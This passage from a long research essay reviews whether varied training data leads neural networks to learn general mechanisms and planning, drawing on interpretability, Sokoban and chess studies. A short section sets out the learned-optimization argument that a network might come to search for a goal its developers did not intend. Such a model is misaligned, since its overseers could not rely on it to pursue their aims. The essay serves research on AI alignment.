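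They then tested each fact in templates it hadn't appeared in during training. When the templates put facts in different places, networks that had seen each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors on the new combinations, although they recalled the same facts almost perfectly in the templates used to train them on those facts. When every template put facts in the same place, low variety slowed learning but didn't prevent it, because position alone was a reliable clue.

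After about 3,000 steps, networks trained on a moderate number of combinations recalled facts best. By 16,000 steps the most varied training had caught up, but most of the least varied runs never recovered. The version of *Facts in Stats* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning concludes that the best level of diversity depends on the training budget. A short experiment could therefore miss a benefit that takes time to appear, just as the flexible type in Potts's mechanism could die out before conditions changed.

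In the regression experiments, the general rule did slightly worse on the training tasks than memorising did. Here the general solution has no such disadvantage, because a network that separates facts from templates predicts the training data as well as any network can. Low variety makes gradient descent less likely to reach that solution, but doesn't make the solution itself any worse.

Behnia and colleagues traced the failure by copying parts of a network trained on varied data into a new one and training the rest on unvaried data. The new network could place facts correctly in unfamiliar templates if it received a copy of either the attention patterns or the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input). To recall the right fact, it also needed a copy of the unembedding layer, which turns the network's final internal state into scores for the next token.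 Performance fell again when the researchers let the copied features change during further training on unvaried data. Parter and colleagues' evolved circuits similarly lost their flexibility once the goal stopped changing.

These experiments show a clear mechanism for one benefit of breadth. Training on a fact in many contexts lets the network store it independently of any one context, which makes the fact reusable. But looking up a pair of tokens is still recall, and the experiments include no problems that require reasoning.

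### Procedures without topics

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the reverse and trains networks on data with procedures but no subject matter. Simple programs generate strings of symbols. Some strings contain nested brackets that must close in the right order. Others show a random list followed by the same list sorted, reversed or stripped of duplicates. Still others come from a cellular automaton, in which a row of 0s and 1s changes according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. The network trains on these strings first and on an ordinary dataset afterwards.

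Practice with brackets raised the accuracy of small two-layer networks from about 10% to 98% on a task that required retrieving one item from a list of 30 labelled items. Both tasks require the network to look back for a matching symbol, which may explain the transfer. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each practice sequence. The shuffled data contained the same symbols in the same numbers, so the benefit depended on their order, which a diversity score that ranks random tokens highest fails to capture.

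Different procedures helped with different skills and sometimes harmed others. The table gives percentage accuracy after practice with two of these procedures. In reversed addition, the network writes the units first, so it can carry into the next digit it writes.

| Practice before the test | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
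| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Components from both networks | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

For the last row, the team took the attention layers from the network that had removed duplicates and the feed-forward layers from the one that had run the automaton, and trained the combination on each test. It outperformed both original networks on three of the four tests. The skills were evidently stored in parts that could be separated and recombined. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, had likewise linked particular kinds of data to particular skills. A network built this way is broad because it contains several useful components, so it resembles Cosmides and Tooby's collection of specialised programs more than one universal reasoner.

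The practice also made ordinary language easier to learn. After training on 2.1 million symbols of procedural data, a network needed only 55% of the 655 million tokens of web text that the standard network used to reach the same loss. Each practice symbol therefore replaced about 140 tokens of text. The reduction was smaller for code, where the network needed 67% of the data, and for mathematics, where it needed 86%. Jiang and colleagues also found gains in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, though that is still small by current standards.

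Their most direct test of breadth mixed two procedures in different proportions while keeping the total amount of practice fixed. One procedure removed duplicates from a list, and the other merged two lists without duplicates. Several mixtures led to better predictions of text or code than either procedure alone. The result gives some support to the idea that the benefits of varied procedures add up, but these two procedures are very similar, so it provides little evidence about what would happen with hundreds of unrelated ones.

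### Which documents a model learns from

Web text mixes procedures with everything else, so another approach is to start from a trained model's answer and look for the documents that contributed to it. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changed. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result without retraining, using influence functions:

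influence of document *x* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer, *L*(*x*) is its loss on the document, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. *H* describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and so how far the weights would move if the document counted for more in training. A document has a large positive influence if counting it for more would change the weights in a way that makes the answer much more likely.

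The team applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

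For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample with answers to the intermediate steps, but these were not among the most influential. The most influential documents tended to show a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one that explained how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

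Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, as one would expect if the model had learned a method and reused it. But Ruis and colleagues found no such correlation for most pairs of questions from different mathematical tasks. Pretraining therefore seems to have given these models methods that generalise within a family of problems, with little sign of a single method that works across families.

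Two limitations make the second finding less secure than the first. The calculation covered only the feed-forward layers and treated attention as fixed, although attention layers contain induction heads and other mechanisms that many tasks could share. The sample was also a small part of the training data, so it may have missed some highly influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the documents they found were so relevant. They report that code was influential for all of their mathematical tasks, so code is a good place to look for data from which models learn something more widely useful.

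### Evidence of shared mechanisms

Looking inside a model can reveal shared processing that influence scores miss. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features (internal patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) were active in all three languages, including features for smallness and for opposites. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. Other features determined the language of the reply.

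In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes this as evidence of a shared abstract space in which meanings exist before the model puts them into a particular language. It also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Sharing therefore seems to increase as models grow, whereas one would expect the opposite if extra room only allowed more memorising. But the larger model may also have had different training data, and the researchers did not compare models trained on one language with models trained on many, so the study shows that the mechanism is shared without showing that multilingual data caused the sharing.

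In the study's best-known case, the model had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had guessed that it would write word by word and look for a rhyme only near the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The same changes made elsewhere in the text did not redirect the ending.

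The model's representation of a word it had not yet written was therefore shaping the words that led up to it. This is good evidence that the model was not retrieving complete stored responses, because when the researchers replaced the planned ending, the model wrote a different line to fit. But the study establishes this mechanism only for rhyme in one model, and does not show that models plan the end of a proof or the last step of a recipe in the same way.

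Later work suggests that even the rhyme result varies between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the line, and in the other models the signal apparently had little effect.

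*What's the plan?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, seems to contradict this finding. It reports that in many models, researchers could change a rhyme or the answer to a question by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the network's activity. The two findings can both be true if many models follow such a signal when researchers strengthen it but don't depend on it in ordinary use. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter test in which the planned word must also cause the wording that prepares for it. Some models passed in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

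### Evidence of fragments

Accurate predictions can come from a mechanism that is useless for anything else. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it briefly to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had been using Newton's law would have had most of what it needed, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

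*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

The forces the network predicted did not follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned ways to continue orbits without learning the single rule that generates them all.

The orbits were numerous but contained only one procedure, so the experiment is a better test of quantity than of breadth. A network can also predict an orbit without calculating any force. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and a network rewarded only for predicting positions does not need the explanation. Training on falling objects, tides and orbits together might have favoured the law they share. Vafa and colleagues also tested several broadly trained language models from 2025, whose training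 text had certainly included Newton's law, and found that they too failed to apply it when they had to infer forces from examples. Having a general rule in the training data therefore did not ensure that the models used it.

Results on arithmetic are similar in models trained on broad text. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of a model from different stages of training and found that its "bag of heuristics" was already the main source of correct answers early on. The heuristics were not left over from an older method that a better one had replaced.

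A model's accuracy at a fixed procedure can also depend on how probable the answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The rule works equally well for any message, so a mechanism that only applied the rule would have been equally accurate on both.

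In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In the cipher task, it scored 92% on probable messages and 47% on improbable ones. Both scores were far higher than GPT-4's, but a gap remained. These models are now old, so their scores are not good estimates for the models of 2026. The retest shows that a model can become much better at a procedure while a bias from pretraining still affects how well it carries out that procedure.

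*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed ordinary word prediction in more than 1,400 saved copies of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the passage. The pattern was much the same whether a model had trained on the Pile or on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's data.

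This suggests that breadth does little to change how models predict most words, at least between those two datasets, which score close together on Lee and colleagues' measure (0.22 and 0.25). Smith, Reddy and Schwab similarly report in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* that models trained on different subsets of the same data became more alike in their predictions as training continued. But most words in ordinary prose are easy to predict from nearby words, and the interesting abilities could show up in predictions of the few that are not. A model that solves an equation correctly and one that guesses the answer may differ on only one token in a hundred.

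The evidence of sharing and the evidence of fragments are partly compatible, because a mechanism can be made of fragments and still serve many tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mechanism for addition is an example, since part of it is also used for citations. The strongest evidence of sharing concerns one kind of content in several formats, such as the same relation in three languages. There is less evidence that different procedures share machinery, and it comes mainly from transfer between tasks in small networks. Ruis and colleagues looked for such sharing in larger models and found little evidence of it.

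### ARC-AGI-3

Performance on unfamiliar tasks gives a different kind of evidence, because a model is unlikely to have stored answers to problems its developers never saw. *ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, presents such a test, a set of small interactive games without instructions. An agent has to act to find out what its controls do and what counts as success, and then reach the goal. People can solve all of the games.

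At first, the best score from a leading AI model was about 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% in *Claude Opus 5* in July 2026, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that September. The foundation does not publish the games used for these scores, so the models probably did not achieve them by recalling particular solutions. The improvement was very large by the second of the three meanings of "general", competence on new tasks.

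Broad pretraining alone can't explain this result, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already trained on an enormous range of text and still scored almost nothing. After pretraining, developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, often in many generated environments of the kind described earlier, and this may have given the models practice in exploring and correcting mistakes. The models also reason at length before they act, which lets them try out and discard explanations without changing their weights.

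A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that passes observations to the model and returns its actions to the game. The foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and, on the same day, 99.9% for the same model with a different harness. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input. Pretraining cannot explain the 37-point difference, because it was the same in both cases.

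To measure what breadth contributed, researchers would have to repeat Petty and colleagues' design on a larger scale. They would train several models on equal amounts of narrow and broad data, then give them all the same reinforcement learning, reasoning time and harness. They would probably also need easier games. If every model scored close to zero, as the leading ones did in March 2026, researchers could not detect any advantage from broad data.

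## Whether breadth favours search over stored responses

A mechanism can be general without being a search. Ridge regression can fit any set of eight coefficients, but it has no goal and doesn't compare courses of action. Retargetable search compares courses of action against a goal, and it still works when someone changes the goal.

Suppose two machines give driving directions among 100 towns. The first is a table that stores a route for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of towns. The second is a planner that stores a map of 250 roads and tries combinations of them, keeping the shortest one that reaches the destination. When a new road connects a 101st town, the planner needs one more road on its map, while the table needs 200 more routes. If a driver wants to avoid toll roads, the planner can run the same procedure with a different way of ranking routes, but the table has no answer stored.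 As with the two adding machines, we cannot distinguish the planner from the table by testing them only on familiar requests.

The LessWrong essay *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as one that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that this definition seems to include the matrix formula for least squares. He would reserve the word "search" for processes that produce proposals and evaluate them.

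The essay also argues that people rarely compare complete plans. Someone who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, because free hours are scarcer than shops, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. *Searching for Search* says that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the usual examples suggest. A network could therefore search without anything like a chess program's tree of moves, which makes search harder to recognise by examining the network's internals.

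### The argument from varied tasks

The best-known argument that varied tasks favour search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They worried that a trained network might search for ways to achieve a goal its developers had not intended. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition, because its designer did the searching for a way to keep water in the bottle.

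One argument for search is that a procedure for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn through a long maze. If training favours short solutions, it might produce the procedure even when the training data contain only one maze. Varied tasks strengthen the pressure towards a general procedure when they differ in detail but share a structure, as chess positions do.

The other part is about where to spend effort. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total budget *P*. It can spend *f*(*x*) of this on building a search process of power *x* and divide the rest among the situations as ready-made responses. The amount of optimisation available in each situation is then

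(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

The search term isn't divided by *N*, because the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues don't specify *f*, but if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* is 10,000, the best division is as follows.

| Kinds of situation | Search | Ready-made responses, per situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 |
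| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Search is hardly worth building when there are two kinds of situation, but with 200 the whole budget should go into search, because stored responses alone would provide only 50 units per situation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that many of its assumptions are questionable.

### Length, computation and shared heuristics

The argument about length requires training to favour short descriptions, but weight decay penalises large weights instead. Ten thousand weights of 0.01 have the same sum of squares as one weight of 1, but take far longer to write down. Ivan Vendrov raised this objection in the comments on johnswentworth's essay. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics hinting that the two penalties might be nearly equivalent.

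In experiments, training seems to favour simpler solutions, but not reliably enough to guarantee the shortest one. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which penalises solutions that take more space to write down, predicted small transformers' behaviour well. But in Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks, weight decay helped only slightly, while a penalty that removed connections produced full generalisation.

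A search also needs enough computation to finish, and a transformer puts each token through a fixed number of layers. Hubinger and colleagues expected that any pressure to use less computation would favour ready-made heuristics over search. They expected memory to favour search, because a network with memory can save intermediate results and keep working on them.

Researchers know exactly how far a fixed number of layers can reach when a network has to say which points in a graph are connected by a path. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can handle any graph whose connected points are at most 3^*L* links apart. Each layer can triple the distance covered, so two layers can handle paths of 9 links and three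 can handle 27. They also prove that, if none of its weights is negative, the network must fail on some graph with connected points 3^*L* + 1 links apart.

Connectivity is a fairly easy case because the network only has to determine whether a path exists. Comparing long sequences of moves that each change the board can take far more computation. Language models can partly get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token adds another pass through the layers.

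The weakest assumption in the toy model is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Suppose instead that 10% of the effort spent on ready-made responses helps in every situation. The total for each situation becomes

(0.1 + 0.9 ÷ *N*) × (*P* − *f*(*x*)) + *x*

A modest amount of sharing removes most of the advantage of search. With 200 kinds of situation, it lowers the best amount of search from 100 units to about 5, and adding more kinds of situation cannot raise that amount above 5.

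Shared heuristics can be retargetable. A driver can follow the rule "take the road that points most nearly towards the destination" for any destination without comparing routes, though the rule can fail at a river with no bridge. Johnswentworth expects heuristics to depend more on the environment than on the goal, and expects search to use them. How much search a network adds to its heuristics probably depends on how often they fail and how much those failures matter.

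In another comment on the essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that real agents often face problems unlike any they have met before, and that this creates direct pressure towards generality when failure is fatal. He suspected that human intelligence arose this way. His view is close to Potts's hypothesis and has the same difficulty, because selection can act only on problems that ancestors faced.

### What a competent agent must contain

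Another approach is to prove what any sufficiently competent agent must have learned, however it was trained. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not making the best decision, and a causal model describes which variables affect which others and how strongly.

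The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent bets each morning on whether a lawn is wet, which it is 80% of the time. Someone announces that they will keep the lawn dry on a fraction *q* of mornings, chosen at random. The probability of a wet lawn becomes 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so a perfect agent switches its bet when *q* passes 0.375. An observer who knows only the value of *q* at which the agent switches can calculate the original 80%. Repeating the test with the lawn's sprinkler turned off shows how much the sprinkler affects the chance that the lawn is wet.

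In almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, an observer can work out the causal relations among all the variables that affect the reward from an agent's perfect decisions. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links. The conditions are demanding. The agent has to handle every local change to every variable in the environment, including mixtures of changes, although it is allowed to know which change has occurred. Its best decision must depend on the environment, but its decisions must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This last condition excludes most games and journeys, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

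In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions change their surroundings, and varied the goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two possible actions. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

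Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. An observer who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with up to 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with up to 101. An agent with a 90% failure rate on goals with up to 901 sub-goals must also contain a model with an error of at most 0.07.

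The observer works out the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action opens a jammed door 70% of the time. In 100 tries, the agent can aim to open the door either more than *k* times or at most *k* times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. A good agent switches from the first goal to the second when *k* rises past about 70, so the value of *k* at the switch reveals the probability.

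The need for a world model comes from goals with several steps, not from breadth alone. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour. The agent does not have to master every long goal, because the proof uses only *n* fairly simple ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reduces the requirement further, to goals that combine only two different sub-goals, and extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything.

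Real agents often fail completely at some goals, which violates the condition on failure rates. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They suggest that their theorem could make special theories of human cognition unnecessary, including those based on uncertain resources or social life. An animal that had to succeed at simple navigation tasks on its first attempt would need a world model, which could then support many other abilities. But the theorem doesn't establish whether selection would produce such an animal. Animals can survive with heuristics that fail on many long tasks, and most can try again after a small mistake.

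An agent can also have a world model without searching. A table could list a good action for every situation and goal that the theorem covers, and an observer could recover the probabilities from its answers even though the table does no searching. Richens and colleagues likewise say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Such a table would be impractically large for long goals, since 20 states allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten destinations. That makes a compact mechanism more likely, but this conclusion comes from the earlier argument about length, not from the theorem.

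### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it searches. Sokoban is useful for this because boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network with memory on generated levels. They gave it rewards but no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 92% for an ordinary convolutional network (a type designed for images). It also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. Guez and colleagues took this behaviour as a sign of planning but did not look for the mechanism.

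Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's activity whether a box would later be pushed off a given square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions for all the squares traced routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one.

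Bush and colleagues then changed the plans by altering the network's activity. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. When they made this change at the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of trials if the change concerned its own path and 80.6% if it concerned a box's path. Random changes of similar size succeeded in only 28% and 4% of trials. The plans also became readable at about the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra time, which is the kind of match Naomi Saphra recommends checking for.

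The plans reach far ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict the network's actions about 50 steps in advance. The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed a box.

In a later study from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified part of the mechanism. They found groups of activations that each stand for movement in one direction, and the weights between them extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it. Wiping the memory of the 59 groups that store routes reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while wiping 37 others reduced it by only 10.5%. Strengthening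 the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce search. The network can handle new arrangements of boxes and targets, so its search is retargetable within Sokoban. But its goal is always to put boxes on targets, and its weights encode how the boxes move. Like ridge regression, the network is general only within one family of tasks. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

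### Look-ahead in chess

Chess provides further evidence. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a conventional search program, but the network can also choose moves alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. They replaced its activity on one square at a time with activity from an altered version of the puzzle. Doing this to the square where the player's second move would end reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Most other squares had a much smaller effect.

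*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were especially likely to require look-ahead, so neither study shows that the network plans most of its moves.

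A network may look ahead and still not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela's network favours the right move partway through its computation but ends up favouring another. The study attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Search and stored responses can therefore compete inside one network. Similarly, language models that represent a coming rhyme do not always use it.

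### Changing the training data

The Sokoban and chess studies show that networks can learn to search, but not that varied data caused it. Two studies of paths through graphs changed the training data directly. The earlier one, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), compares networks trained on different collections of graphs with the same input size. In randomly generated graphs, problems become exponentially rarer with each additional step of lookahead they require. A network trained on these graphs had low accuracy on problems that required five steps, although such problems occurred in training. When the researchers made every lookahead distance equally common, the network became nearly perfect and could also handle distances absent from training.

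Ye and colleagues found that some kinds of variety can prevent a network from learning the general method. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. Two layers are enough to handle paths of 9 links, the longest in a ten-point chain.

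The cause was the training graphs with longer paths. A two-layer network cannot trace those paths, so these graphs rewarded the shortcut of guessing that two points are connected if both have many links. Removing these graphs led both the simplified and the standard transformers to learn the exact method, so narrower data produced the more general mechanism.

The two results are compatible if a network needs many difficult problems but few that exceed its capacity. Random variety does not guarantee either condition. Web text presumably also contains many more short chains of inference than long ones, so its breadth may encourage search less than one would expect from the number of subjects it covers. But both studies concern finding paths, and neither tests whether a network can pursue a different kind of goal.

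Guez and colleagues have already done part of the relevant experiment in Sokoban. They trained some networks on small sets of levels and found that these networks still generalised well, but they measured only behaviour. Applying Bush and colleagues' methods to networks trained on different numbers of levels would test whether more varied training leads networks to plan more or just gives them better heuristics.

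## Where pretraining and evolution select differently

Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks support premise 3, that gradient descent responds to variety as natural selection does, but they were small systems built to show that similarity. Human evolution and the pretraining of a language model differ in what they change, how they measure success, the order in which variety arrives, how densely examples cover the possibilities, and how much they penalize extra capacity. Some of these differences make general mechanisms more likely in networks than in animals, and others make them less likely.

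### A genome that builds a learner

Natural selection changes genomes, and a genome contains very little of what an adult knows. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argues that people who compare evolution with training match the wrong parts. He matches the genome with the programmers' code, a person's lifetime of learning with the training run, and an adult's thinking with the trained network. Evolution then corresponds to how the engineers arrived at the code.

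Byrnes's main evidence is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He accepts that counting synapses overstates what a brain stores, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store nothing, but he thinks the gap is wide enough that nearly all of a person's knowledge must come from learning. Gradient descent has no such limit, because it can adjust every weight in a network, and 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes.

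A network can lower its pretraining loss by storing knowledge that no genome has room for, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. Byrnes imagines training a network to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz. The network can succeed by learning from the book during the task or by knowing the contents beforehand. In evolution, prior knowledge hardly reduces the benefit of learning, because newborns know so little. On this point, pretraining gives less reason than evolution to expect a general learner.

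In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues tested such a bottleneck. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, as if passing them through a genome, then used the result to initialise new networks. Before any training, some of these performed almost as well as the trained originals. On complex problems, but not simple ones, the compression also helped networks learn new tasks. This supports Byrnes's view that a bottleneck favours reusable structure, but it also shows that a small genome can encode abilities as well as a capacity to learn.

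The strongest reply to Byrnes is that gradient descent produces learners anyway. Raventós and colleagues' networks stored a method for fitting new tasks, even though training could have written answers into the weights instead. Training also continues to reward learning as a network's knowledge grows. A network cannot know the names in a new story or the variables in a new program in advance, so even one that had memorised a library would have to use page one of a new book to predict page two. The conflict Byrnes describes applies mainly to facts that recur across documents. He accepted that GPT-3 could work some things out from its input, but argued that it could not keep expanding its knowledge that way, partly because the input has a limited length.

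Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a different mismatch, between how fast animals learn and how fast their genes change. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, which some writers infer from the speed of human progress after millions of years of slow evolution. Pope thinks that speed has a cause specific to evolution. What an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection makes only one slight change to the species' genes each generation. If a brain changes twice a second, it goes through about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation. Culture preserved some of this learning. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 passed into culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes.

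Developers do not train AI systems by running billions of learning steps, deleting the learner and then adjusting its design once. Researchers have tried nested training on a smaller scale, which they call meta-learning. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compare its outer loop to evolution and its inner loop to development. Pope cites one well-known method that used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner loop, and a later study that got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computing. Copying evolution's two levels does not guarantee a fast learner, because the system may mostly reuse features the outer loop already found.

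Pope also argues that human breadth came from each generation widening the "training data" available to the next, partly through science, rather than from a small change to the brain. If he is right, premise 1 gives the wrong explanation of human generality, but the case for broad data is stronger, because pretraining text is a record of that accumulated culture. It would then be more useful to compare pretraining with education than with evolution.

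But his account of animals is too simple. Many young animals learn by watching their parents, and beavers inherit dams, so not everything a generation achieves is lost. Apes raised in human homes receive much of the same data as children but do not acquire the same abilities, so the design of the learner must matter as well as the data.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that passing on ideas is only part of how knowledge grows. People must also select the good ideas and build on them without limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without receiving any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense and keep the results. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models could accumulate such improvements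 only within a single input or during training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does select good ideas and build on them, but it comes after pretraining. His argument therefore weakens the claim that broad text is enough, but doesn't count against using it as a starting point.

### What each score rewards

Under simple assumptions, the long-run success of a population and the training score of a language model obey the same equation. Suppose each generation meets one of several conditions, and condition *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ. A lineage that cannot tell which is coming hedges its bets by preparing a fraction *b*ᵢ of its offspring for each. Only the offspring with the right preparation survive, and they multiply by *f*ᵢ, so the whole lineage multiplies by *f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. Because growth compounds, the long-run rate is the average of the logarithm of this factor:

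growth = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln *f*ᵢ + Σ *p*ᵢ ln *b*ᵢ

The lineage's bets affect only the last term. Now suppose that, after a certain passage of text, token *i* comes next with frequency *p*ᵢ and a language model gives it probability *q*ᵢ. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its average is

loss = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

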